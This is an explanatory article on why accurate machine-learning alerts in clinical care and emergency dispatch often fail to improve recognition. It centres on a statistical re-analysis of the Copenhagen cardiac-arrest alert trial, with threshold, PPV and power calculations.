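# Why Accurate AI Alerts May Not Improve Clinical Recognition

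## How is an AI alert meant to change a clinical decision?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient while they are making a decision. Older systems follow fixed rules, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders two drugs that interact badly. Newer ones use a statistical or machine-learning model to estimate from the patient's data how likely it is that something is wrong or soon will be. If the estimate is high enough, the software alerts a nurse, a doctor or a dispatcher. The alert is useful if that person then recognises an emergency they would otherwise have missed, or recognises one sooner.

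In a randomized trial in 2018 and 2019, Copenhagen's emergency call centre tested whether alerts from software that analysed calls as callers spoke would help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) report in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* that, across about 169,000 calls, the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. Among the arrests the model flagged, dispatchers who saw its alerts recognised 93.1%, compared with 90.5% for dispatchers who saw no alerts, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.15). Both rates are above 77.5% because they exclude arrests the model missed. An alert can fail at any of the several steps between the model's calculation and the dispatcher's decision.

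### From a score to an alert

The model itself produces only a number, so someone has to choose the alert threshold, the level at which that number triggers an alert. In Copenhagen, the software recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far in the call, and issued an alert once the probability passed a threshold the researchers had fixed in advance. A lower threshold catches more arrests but produces more false alerts, while a higher one does the reverse.

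The counts below are invented. They describe 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have the condition, and one model at two thresholds.

| Alert threshold | Cases flagged | Cases missed | Non-cases flagged | Non-cases left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 40 | 10 | 95 | 855 |
| Lower | 45 | 5 | 190 | 760 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model detects. At the higher threshold, it detects 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Clinicians notice the PPV most directly because they see the alerts and have no reason to think about the 855 non-cases without one.

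Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity to 90% but lowers specificity to 80% and the PPV to 19%. The software catches five more patients but also falsely flags 95 more people.

Real systems also have to trade sensitivity against false alerts. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) tested an emergency department model for sepsis, the organ failure that an infection can set off. With the threshold at a probability of 0.05, the model detected 76.4% of cases and produced about 9.6 false alerts a day. A threshold of 0.036 would have raised sensitivity to 80.1% and false alerts to 12 a day. False alerts can increase much faster when sensitivity is already high. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* (2026), a model had to flag 37 of every 100 intensive-care patients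 to identify 90% of those who would die within 30 days. With a limit of 10 flags per 100 patients, it still identified 52% of the deaths, and its PPV rose from 26% to 55%.

How many false alarms is one more detected case worth? *Selecting patients for randomized trials* (2006) offers a way to make the answer explicit. The clinician states the largest number of patients they would treat to prevent one bad event, called the threshold number needed to treat. Then:

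Net benefit = decrease in event rate − (intervention rate ÷ threshold number needed to treat)

Suppose that staff in the invented example act on every alert and that acting on a true case always prevents the harm. Staff who would treat at most 15 patients to prevent one event should keep the higher threshold, which has a net benefit of 0.031, against 0.029 for the lower one. Staff who would treat up to 30 should use the lower threshold, which has a net benefit of 0.037, against 0.036 for the higher one. The two thresholds tie at 20 because lowering the threshold adds 100 alerts and prevents five more events, or one event per 20 extra alerts. Accuracy figures alone cannot determine which threshold to use, because the choice also depends on a judgement about how much wasted effort is acceptable to avoid the harm of a missed case.

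Workload can also limit how many alerts a model should send. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models for improving palliative and end-of-life care outcomes* (2021) compared several models, with each threshold set to flag 10% of patients, or about six alerts a day. Depending on the model, it took 5.4 to 10.9 alerts for one patient to benefit.

An alert threshold that suits one hospital may be wrong for another. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied a model from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software. The model scores each patient's sepsis risk from 0 to 100. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, even though each had tuned the model on its own past patients. At the thresholds that detected 60% of cases, positive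 predictive value (PPV) ranged from 13% to 26% across the four health systems.

A model's PPV also depends on whether it is calculated per hospital stay or per prediction. For the same Epic model, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports a PPV of 14.5% per hospital stay but only about 4% per prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one.

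### From a correct prediction to a benefit

Researchers who evaluate medical tests have long treated accuracy as only a first step. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* says that a test's effect on health depends on its accuracy, on whether the result changes what clinicians do, and on whether the changed treatment works. An alert can fail at more points than a test that a doctor has ordered and is waiting for. It must fire in time, the clinician must notice it, believe it and change what they do because of it, and that change must help the patient.

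Whether an alert is early depends on when clinicians first suspect the problem. Wong and colleagues measured how long the sepsis model's correct alerts came before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. The median lead was 1.4 hours at one health system and 7.1 hours at another. An hour and a half may be enough time to give an antibiotic, but it leaves little to spare if the nurse is busy. For this reason, Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* that a slightly less accurate model with a reliable four-hour lead may be worth more than a more accurate one whose alerts come late or amid many false ones.

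Whether staff believe an alert depends partly on the threshold that triggers it, because the threshold affects how many alerts are false. Staff who receive many false alerts tend to respond less to all alerts, an effect known as alert fatigue.

An accurate alert may not change a decision even when the clinician believes it. The clinician may already be doing what it recommends, or may agree but have no means to act. Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, simulated the second problem at Stanford Hospital, keeping the model's accuracy the same throughout. The model estimated which patients were likely to die within a year, so that doctors could offer them advance care planning, a conversation about what care the patient would want. If doctors had time for only one such conversation a day, the hospital captured just under half of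 the maximum benefit the predictions could bring. Time for three a day captured much more. But the benefit was only 66% of the maximum when the simulation also assumed that planning took an average of two days to complete and was impossible for one suitable patient in ten for non-clinical reasons.

*Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* notes that even a 99% accurate test may not improve anyone's health if no effective treatment exists.

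The losses at each step multiply. Suppose 100 patients have a condition and the model detects 80 of them (all percentages here are invented). The alert fires in time for 90% of those, which leaves 72 patients, and clinicians notice 90% of these alerts, which leaves 65. They believe 70% of the alerts they notice, which leaves 45. Half of the alerts they believe change what they do, so 23 patients get different care, and that care helps 60% of them, or 14 patients.

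A model with 80% sensitivity has helped only 14% of the patients it was for, though no single step in that chain looks disastrous. If the model improved to detect 90 of the 100 patients with no extra false alarms, 15 would benefit. If the model stayed the same but the share of believed alerts that change the action rose from 50% to 60%, 16 would benefit. If the hospital instead reached 90% sensitivity by lowering the threshold, and the extra false alarms cut belief in the alerts from 70% to 60%, 13 would benefit, one fewer than with the original threshold.

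This pattern predates AI. Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, describe a "leaky pipe" of seven steps between published research and the patient, from the clinician's awareness of a finding to the patient's adherence to the treatment. Losses at these steps help explain why clinicians, on average, routinely follow no more than a third of evidence-based guideline recommendations.

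The losses measured with a real alert look similar to the invented ones. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where a model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. About 8% of visits reached the alert threshold, a risk of 2%. In 289 of those visits, a pop-up alert urged the clinician to assess the patient's risk in person. Clinicians chose to do so in 121 visits, and reviewers found a documented assessment in 63. Some clinicians may have asked the questions without recording the answers. The trial could not measure whether the alert improved patients' outcomes, because the records showed no suicidal thoughts or attempts in the month after any visit.

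Few studies record what happens between an alert and the patient's outcome. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026), a review of published work, found verified measures of workflow or process in only 13 records (4.7%). If a trial with disappointing results reports only the model's accuracy and the patients' death rate, readers can't tell whether staff missed the alerts, disbelieved them, or followed them without improving outcomes. Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026), in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, therefore recommend recording who saw an alert, what they did next and what followed. They add that it is easier to link an alert to immediate outcomes, such as the time to action, than to distant ones, such as mortality.

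People in the same hospital may disagree about which step counts as success. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), administrators called an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events. The clinicians who received the alerts wanted them to change care and improve outcomes.

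### Three ways to deliver the same prediction

Whether a clinician notices a prediction depends heavily on how it is delivered. An interrupting alert blocks the screen until the clinician responds. A passive score is displayed in the patient's record or on a dashboard, where clinicians have to look to see it. Advice on request appears only when the clinician opens a tool or asks a question.

The Vanderbilt trial compared the first two. The pop-up appeared in half of the flagged visits. In the other half, a summary panel showed the words "elevated suicide risk score", and hovering over them opened the same content. Both versions used the same model and threshold. Walsh and colleagues found that clinicians decided to assess the patient in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the panel. The researchers counted these decisions from clicks in the tool, so they could have missed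 doctors who read the panel and simply asked the patient. But assessments documented in the written notes were also more common with the pop-up, at 22% of visits compared with 4% for the panel. In the same clinics a year earlier, with no alert, the rate was 8%.

Interrupting alerts take attention from other things, and frequent ones contribute to alert fatigue. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* recommends keeping them for severe risks and showing lesser risks on demand, because users overlook unobtrusive warnings of high risk and resent pop-ups about low risk. Interruption is unsuitable in some settings. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* describes an operating-room system whose designers feared that a pop-up might appear during a patient's emergency, so they chose a coloured notice at the side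 of the screen. They call it active, meaning readily visible, and non-interruptive. Copenhagen's alert was of the same type. It was displayed conspicuously on the dispatcher's main screen but did not otherwise interfere with the work, and the dispatcher could ignore it.

The least intrusive kind of alert gives advice only when the clinician asks for it. The tool in *Increasing efficacy of primary care-based counseling for diabetes prevention* was optional because prediabetes is one of many things competing for time in a routine appointment, so it had to be good enough for doctors to choose it. This approach is reasonable for a slow condition that the doctor already knows about, but it works poorly for a missed emergency because a clinician who suspects nothing has no reason to ask.

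Alerts can vary in who receives them as well as in form. In *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026) also found hospitals that put high-risk patients on a worklist, linked the alert to a ready-made set of orders, or paged a whole team.

### Clinician alone, AI alone, clinician with AI

Judging whether an alert improves decisions requires three measurements: the accuracy of clinicians without the AI, the accuracy of the model's output on its own (standalone performance), and the accuracy of clinicians' final decisions after they have seen that output (combined performance). Much confusion about medical AI comes from quoting standalone performance as if it were combined performance.

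*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses these measurements to define two kinds of success. Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. The paper illustrates the difference with non-medical experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. This is augmentation without synergy, because people did better with the AI than without it but worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%, which is synergy.

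Augmentation is the easier standard when the AI performs better than people, because they can meet it by accepting every answer the AI gives. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that this raises the question of why a person should be involved at all, apart from ethical and legal reasons. In medicine those reasons are often enough to keep a person involved, so augmentation is still worth having.

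All three measurements must use the same metric, because the ranking can change from one metric to another. The Copenhagen model had higher sensitivity than the dispatchers but lower specificity, so neither was more accurate on both. The trial tested for augmentation by comparing one metric, the share of arrests that dispatchers recognised, with and without the alerts.

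## What happened when emergency dispatchers received cardiac arrest alerts?

When a person's heart stops, someone has to start cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) within minutes, using chest compressions to keep some blood moving. The chance of survival falls by 10% for each minute before CPR begins, according to *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*, Emergency Medical Services Copenhagen's registry entry for the Copenhagen trial. A dispatcher can talk the caller through CPR long before an ambulance arrives, but must first recognize from the conversation that the heart has stopped.

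*Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies of how dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests. The most frequently reported obstacle was agonal breathing, the gasping that can continue after the heart has stopped. Callers describe it as snoring or weak breathing, and both they and dispatchers often mistake it for normal breathing.

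### The model on recorded calls

Before the trial, the Copenhagen researchers tested their model on old recordings. *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) used 108,607 emergency calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The model, built by the Danish company Corti, transcribed the audio and then classified the text as indicating an arrest or not. The researchers tested it only on recordings that were not used to train it.

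The model detected 84.1% of the arrests, while the dispatchers who had taken the calls recognised 72.5%. The model was also quicker, with a median time to recognition of 44 seconds against 54. But it gave more false alarms, with a specificity of 97.3% against 98.8% for dispatchers and a positive predictive value of 21% against 33%. The model's detection rate and specificity are based on its classification at the end of each recording, which the paper acknowledges is less useful to a dispatcher who is still on the phone.

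These figures describe standalone performance. How much an alert could add also depends on how often the model and the dispatchers missed the same patients, which is easy to calculate from the paper's counts.

| | Dispatcher recognised | Dispatcher missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model detected | 655 | 117 | 772 |
| Model missed | 10 | 136 | 146 |
| Total | 665 | 253 | 918 |

Dispatchers and the model mostly missed the same cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised only 10 of the 146 arrests that the model missed. The model detected 84.1% of all arrests, but only 117 of the 253 that dispatchers missed, or 46% (the paper reports 44.5%). Arrests that are hard for dispatchers to recognise tend to be hard for the model too, since both depend on the same conversation. Of the 772 arrests that would have set off an alert, dispatchers recognised 85% without one.

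The caller was beside the patient in 67% of the 117 arrests that only the model detected, compared with 83% of the arrests that dispatchers recognised. Bystanders had also seen the collapse more often in the arrests that only the model detected. This may not have helped, because gasping is common just after a collapse and can mislead the dispatcher. The 2019 paper proposed that an alert could prompt dispatchers to concentrate on breathing and consciousness. Yet the dispatcher had already asked about breathing in 93% of these 117 calls and about consciousness in 87%. A reminder to ask would therefore have changed few of them, because the dispatcher needed a reason to interpret the answers differently.

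### How the trial worked

The randomized trial ran in the same call centre from September 2018 through December 2019. About 70% of the dispatchers were nurses and the rest were paramedics, and all had six weeks of training in emergency calls. The trial used the model from the 2019 study, which now scored each call live, second by second.

When the score passed the alert threshold, a random-number program assigned the call to one of two groups. In the alert group, the words "Suspect cardiac arrest" appeared on the dispatcher's screen. In the control group, the software displayed nothing but logged when the alert would have appeared. Dispatchers who chose to follow an alert had instructions to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately, on suspicion alone.

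The trial could only partly mask dispatchers. Those who saw an alert knew which group the call was in, but those who saw none could not tell whether the model had found nothing or the software had hidden its finding. The evaluators who later listened to the recordings and noted when each dispatcher recognised the arrest did not know which group a call belonged to, and neither did the investigators who analysed the data.

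The program randomized 5,242 calls, and the researchers analyzed 654 of them. Of the rest, 4,283 were false alerts, meaning that the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry had no matching confirmed arrest. The other 305 were real arrests that the researchers excluded under rules they had set beforehand. In some of these, an ambulance crew had witnessed the arrest or someone had started CPR before the call. Others were repeat calls about the same incident, calls from the police, or calls forwarded from a non-emergency service.

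Dropping calls after randomization can bias a trial if the alerts influence which calls are dropped. That seems unlikely here, because nearly all of the reasons for dropping calls predate the alert. The researchers registered the trial publicly in August 2019, eleven months after it began, though the regional ethics committee had waived the requirement to register in advance. In a review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) rated the trial's risk of bias as "some concerns", the middle of three grades.

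### What the alerts changed

None of the outcomes differed by more than chance could explain.

| Outcome | With alerts (318 arrests) | Without alerts (336 arrests) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | 0.15 |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes | 0.90 |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | 0.47 |
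| Mean time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes | 0.82 |

Blomberg and colleagues report their main result, the recognition rate with alerts, as 93.1% in the text but 93.7% in the table. The figure in the text is correct for 296 of 318 calls. The figure in the table matches 296 of 316, so the table may leave out two calls. The printed P value is also hard to reproduce, as a standard two-sided test on the counts in the text gives about 0.23. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion.

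CPR instructions help a patient more directly than recognition does. The table shows that dispatchers in the alert group failed to recognise 22 arrests and recognised another 90 without starting CPR instructions. Some of the callers in those 90 cases may have been unable to reach the patient or may not have needed coaching. The alerts were meant to reduce the number of unrecognised arrests, but recognised arrests without instructions were about four times as common, and even a perfect detector would not have reduced their number.

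The model performed as well live as it had on recordings, so a drop in accuracy cannot explain the result. Across the 169,049 calls it processed, of which 1,110 were arrests, its sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity was 97.4%. Dispatchers had a specificity of 99.6%. Because arrests made up only 0.7% of calls, this difference of 2.2 percentage points left the model with a PPV of 17.8%, compared with 55.8% for dispatchers.

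The researchers calculated that if dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests: 22 that they missed with an alert on the screen and 32 that they missed in the control group. They would also have sent 1,519 more full emergency responses to calls that were not arrests, raising the number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. Almost two-thirds of the false alerts would have required no extra ambulance because dispatchers had already sent a full response for another reason. The trade-off looks worse to a dispatcher than the overall PPV of 17.8% suggests, because an alert that contradicts the dispatcher is less likely to be right than the average alert.

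### How large could the gain have been?

The analysis included only arrests that the model had detected. This was sensible because the other arrests triggered no alerts, so including them would have diluted any effect. But the detected arrests were also the ones that dispatchers find easiest to recognise. Dispatchers without alerts recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%), so alerts could have raised the rate by at most 9.5 percentage points.

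The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10.

The trial's 10-point figure came from the 2019 study, where it was the approximate gap between the model's sensitivity and the dispatchers'. That gap covers all arrests, including those that neither detected. The possible gain in the trial depended instead on the share of model-detected arrests that dispatchers missed, which was 117 of 772, or 15%, in the 2014 recordings. At that rate, a 10-point gain would have required the alerts to prevent two-thirds of the misses. By the time of the trial, dispatchers were missing fewer of these arrests, which made a 10-point gain impossible.

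The result is therefore much less conclusive than "no significant improvement" suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition follows from the counts:

Difference ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the recognition rates with and without alerts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of arrests in each group. This gives an interval of 2.6 ± 4.2 points, or about −1.6 to +6.8. At the lower end, the alerts prevented no misses and may have done slight harm. At the upper end, they gained 6.8 of the 9.5 available points, which would mean preventing about seven in ten misses. The 9.5 is itself an estimate, and allowing for its uncertainty lowers the upper limit to a little under six in ten. The results are therefore consistent with both a useless alert and one that prevented most of the misses.

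The best single estimate lies between the two. Dispatchers in the alert group missed 22 arrests, compared with the roughly 30 they would have missed at the control group's rate. If the alerts caused that difference, they prevented about a quarter of the misses.

How big would a trial have to be to settle the matter? Suppose that alerts prevent half of the misses, so that recognition rises from 90.5% to 95.25%. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the number of arrests needed in each group is:

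n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.0452 + 0.0860) ÷ 0.0475² ≈ 456

The trial had 318 and 336 arrests in its two groups, which gave it about a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. To detect a one-quarter reduction in missed arrests, which its result weakly suggests, it would have needed about 2,100 arrests per group. Copenhagen took 16 months to collect 654 in total. At that pace, reaching the first target would take almost two years and the second more than eight.

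### Did dispatchers ignore the alerts?

Blomberg and colleagues instead conclude that dispatchers appear not to have followed the alerts, and that a sensitive model is not enough unless dispatchers also trust it.

In 22 calls, the patient was in cardiac arrest and the software generated an alert, but the dispatcher still did not recognise the arrest. Limited room for improvement cannot explain these misses, so they support the other explanations. The alert may have come too late in some of the calls, or the dispatcher may not have noticed it.

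The trial does not show how often alerts succeeded. Dispatchers would have recognised most of the 296 recognised arrests anyway, so compliance could make a difference only in the 30 or so that they would otherwise have missed. If alerts led to recognition in eight of those, compliance was poor. If the true number is near the top of the confidence interval, dispatchers followed the alert in more than half of them. It is reasonable to conclude from the best estimate that dispatchers did not comply, but the data don't establish this.

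The timing results add some weight to the authors' view. Dispatchers in the alert group recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after the hidden alert would have appeared in the control group. If dispatchers had acted on the alerts as soon as they saw them, the average in the alert group should have been much shorter. This evidence is also quite uncertain, because recognition times varied widely between calls. The interval for the difference in mean time to recognition, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 15 seconds faster with alerts to 16 seconds slower.

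So the two explanations are compatible. The limit on the possible gain explains why the trial could not have shown the improvement it was designed to detect, and some non-compliance explains why dispatchers missed 22 arrests despite the alerts.

Hildt (2025) notes in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that nobody has studied why the dispatchers responded as they did, but offers some plausible explanations. The dispatchers may have had too little training with the tool or too little trust in it. The alert gave no reasons, so they had no way to check whether it was right. Most alerts were also false, and heeding a false one can take an ambulance away from another patient.

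The researchers' first regret is that they didn't educate dispatchers more. They also raise a problem with the control group. The trial randomized calls rather than dispatchers, so the same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts. A dispatcher who had seen alerts in earlier calls might have learned from them what a less obvious arrest sounds like, and then recognized the next one without help. That would raise the control group's recognition rate and hide a real benefit of the alerts.

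Dispatchers may have paid more attention to cardiac arrest once the machine was in place, even on calls without alerts. They recognised 85% of model-detected arrests in 2014 and 90.5% in the trial's control group. But the two figures are four years apart and their exclusions were not identical, so the rise could have other causes. The trial's first listed aim in its registry entry was to find out whether any improvement came from the alerts or from this greater attention. Comparing calls within a single centre can't answer that, because greater attention would affect both groups.

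The server failures were a smaller problem for the comparison. The call centre received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the model processed only 74.7% of them because the servers were too small for the load. The failures were spread evenly over the day, over dispatchers, and over arrest and non-arrest calls, so they should not have favoured either group. But they did reduce the sample. With working servers, the same 16 months might have yielded about 875 arrests instead of 654, close to the 912 needed to detect a halving of missed arrests.

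The groups also differed somewhat by chance. Seventeen callers in the alert group could not get to the patient, compared with eight in the control group, and dispatchers find such arrests much harder to recognise. On the other hand, the alert group had slightly fewer witnessed arrests, which are also harder to recognise. With only 54 misses in the trial, these small differences could shift the result by a few tenths of a percentage point either way.

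### Later research on emergency calls

No second randomized trial of AI alerts for cardiac arrest calls has appeared. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2024 for ways to improve dispatchers' recognition of arrests, with or without AI, and the Copenhagen trial was the only randomized study they found. Lee and colleagues searched up to August 2026 for studies of AI in emergency call-taking and dispatch. Of the 18 they found published since 2021, only the Copenhagen trial and a Swedish trial on a different problem were randomized. Their search left out conference papers and used only English terms, so it could have missed a study, though probably not a large trial.

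Most of the 18 studies developed a model and tested it only on data from the same source. Only two studies used large language models as their main model. Both used versions of GPT-4o, which is now old, and relied on invented scenarios or simulated calls.

Two of the studies Lee and colleagues reviewed also concern cardiac arrest detection. In Sweden, Byrsell and colleagues (2021) found that a model analysing calls in real time had a sensitivity of 86% and a median time to recognition of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) examined the mistakes the Copenhagen team's model made during the trial period. The model tended to miss an arrest when the caller described the symptoms misleadingly, reported normal breathing or had trouble with the language. Much the same conditions mislead dispatchers, which fits the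 overlap in the 2014 recordings. Both studies measured how well a model detects cardiac arrest, but did not test how dispatchers respond to its alerts.

#### A Swedish trial with a different task

The other randomized trial did find an effect. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied a common situation at two Swedish dispatch centres, in which several low-priority patients are waiting and one ambulance becomes free. The dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the screen then marked the patient whom the model rated at highest risk. In the other half, it showed no rating. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient later found to have the worst vital signs.

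Across 1,245 such situations, dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of cases with the model's rating and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the model's first choice in 80.9% of cases with the rating and 54.0% without it, so seeing the rating changed their decisions.

The potential gain was about the same as in Copenhagen. If the Swedish dispatchers had always followed the model, they would have been right 72.2% of the time, about 10 points above the control group. They achieved 5.8 of those points, or roughly 60%, compared with a best estimate of about a quarter in Copenhagen. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Swedish dispatchers asked for the rating and had to send the ambulance to somebody anyway, so following the model required no extra resources. Copenhagen dispatchers received unrequested warnings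 that were usually false, and acting on one meant sending more vehicles.

The Swedish result is fragile. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63, and Spangler and colleagues report that changing the random seed used to fill in missing vital signs can change whether the result is significant. They stopped at 1,245 situations, short of the planned 1,500. The groups were unequal in size, possibly because some dispatchers repeated the request when the screen showed no rating. Lee and colleagues rated the trial's risk of bias as high.

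Even so, two of its secondary findings are relevant to Copenhagen. The researchers found no learning in the control group, where the odds of a correct choice without the rating stayed flat from month to month over almost four years. That weakens the idea that Copenhagen's control group improved by learning from alerts, although the sound of an arrest may be easier to learn than a pattern in risk scores. The screen also showed whether the model's confidence was high or low, but this did not by itself make dispatchers more selective about when to follow the ratings. They followed high-confidence ratings hardly more often than low-confidence ones (81.7% against 80.3%), even though the high-confidence ratings were more accurate.

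#### Stroke

Stroke is in some ways a better target for alerts than cardiac arrest, because dispatchers miss it more often. According to *LiVE-STROKE*, a Danish study of video calls, Copenhagen's dispatchers recognise 64% of strokes on the emergency line and only 25% on the out-of-hours medical helpline. Alerts could therefore improve recognition far more for stroke, if the model can detect the strokes dispatchers miss.

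Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023), in *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*, tested a Danish model that, like the cardiac arrest model, works from call audio. Practical Neurology's *Study Suggests that AI May Help Identify Stroke More Effectively than Humans* (2023) reports that the model was trained on more than 1.5 million Copenhagen calls from 2015 to 2020, about 7,000 of them for strokes. On calls from 2021, the model did better than the call handlers, but its sensitivity was only 63.0% and its PPV 24.9%, so about three in four of its alerts would have been false.

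Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, combined a model of the call transcript with a second model that used hospital records and prescriptions. On 2,980 calls to the centre in Bergen, Norway, the combination had a sensitivity of 80.6%, a specificity of 79.6% and a PPV of 54.1%. The PPV would be much lower in real use, because the researchers had assembled a set of calls in which 23% were strokes. If strokes made up 1% of calls, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 4%.

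The Bergen operators had missed 14 strokes. The model detected six of them from the conversation alone and nine when it could also use the patient's history. Fourteen cases are too few for a firm estimate, but the improvement suggests a way around the problem in Copenhagen, where the model had only the conversation that the dispatcher was already hearing. A model may detect more of the cases an operator misses if it has information the operator lacks.

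Iversen and colleagues did not compare the model's overall accuracy with the operators', and no operator saw its output during a call. The Norwegian project's registry entry, Haukeland Universitetssykehus' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Support in Medical Emergency Calls*, lists an observational study, not a randomized one. Stroke alerts have not yet been tested the way cardiac arrest alerts were in Copenhagen.

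#### A Canadian study under way

The next direct test of cardiac arrest alerts will probably come from Canada. The Ottawa Hospital's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?* announces a $1.6 million grant for a study in several emergency call centres. The centres will alternate between ordinary call-taking and periods when dispatchers also see the AI's output. The system will display how likely an arrest is and the reasons for its estimate, such as the phrase "making strange sounds", neither of which Copenhagen's alert provided.

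The researchers plan to measure recognition, time to recognition, CPR and survival, as well as whether dispatchers trust and use the system. Alternating periods will not stop dispatchers from carrying what they learn in one period into the next. There may be more room for improvement than in Copenhagen, because The Ottawa Hospital estimates that someone starts CPR in only half of Canadian arrests, whereas the Danish rate of bystander CPR was already 77% in 2018. The study has not yet produced results, but its leader, Christian Vaillancourt, says early testing points to an improvement in survival of about five per cent.

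## How likely is an alert to be right when the clinician disagrees?

An alert can improve recognition only in calls where the dispatcher has not identified an arrest. Alerts are also most likely to be wrong in those calls, because dispatchers who suspect no arrest are usually right. The Copenhagen trial reported enough detail to estimate how often an alert was correct when it contradicted the dispatcher, and whether acting on it would have been worthwhile.

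### Why most alerts for a rare event are false

A model's PPV depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the prevalence, which is the share of all calls or patients that are true cases. True alerts make up a share of all calls equal to sensitivity × prevalence. False alerts make up a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Therefore:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

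This is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives.

Blomberg and colleagues counted 1,110 arrests in 169,049 calls, a prevalence of 0.66%. The model's sensitivity was 85.0%, so it flagged about 944 of the arrests. Its specificity was 97.4%, so it also flagged 2.6% of the other 167,939 calls, or about 4,366. The PPV is 944 ÷ (944 + 4,366), or 17.8%, which matches the published figure.

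Even with a specificity of 97.4%, most alerts were false because for every call about an arrest there were 151 about something else. To reach a PPV of 50%, the model could flag only 944 of the 167,939 other calls, the same as the number of arrests it detected. That would require a specificity of about 99.4%. Better sensitivity would help much less, because a model that detected every arrest with a specificity of 97.4% would still have a PPV of only 20%. Blomberg and colleagues therefore recommend improving specificity to make the alerts more relevant.

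### What changes when the dispatcher disagrees

The PPV in disagreement is the share of correct alerts among those where the clinician would not have acted unprompted. In the trial, if dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised the 54 flagged arrests they missed, but they would also have sent 1,519 needless responses.

PPV in disagreement = 54 ÷ (54 + 1,519) = 3.4%

Dispatchers who gave way to the model every time would have sent 28 needless responses for each additional arrest they recognised.

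This is so far below 17.8% mainly because the dispatcher's judgement is evidence too. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests, so the roughly 167,500 calls they did not identify as arrests included only about 250 arrests. That is about 1 in 670, compared with 1 in 152 for all calls. If the model had detected 85% of these missed arrests, its PPV in these calls would have been about 4.7%. But in the 2014 recordings it detected only 46% of the arrests that dispatchers missed, and at that rate the PPV falls to about 2.6%.

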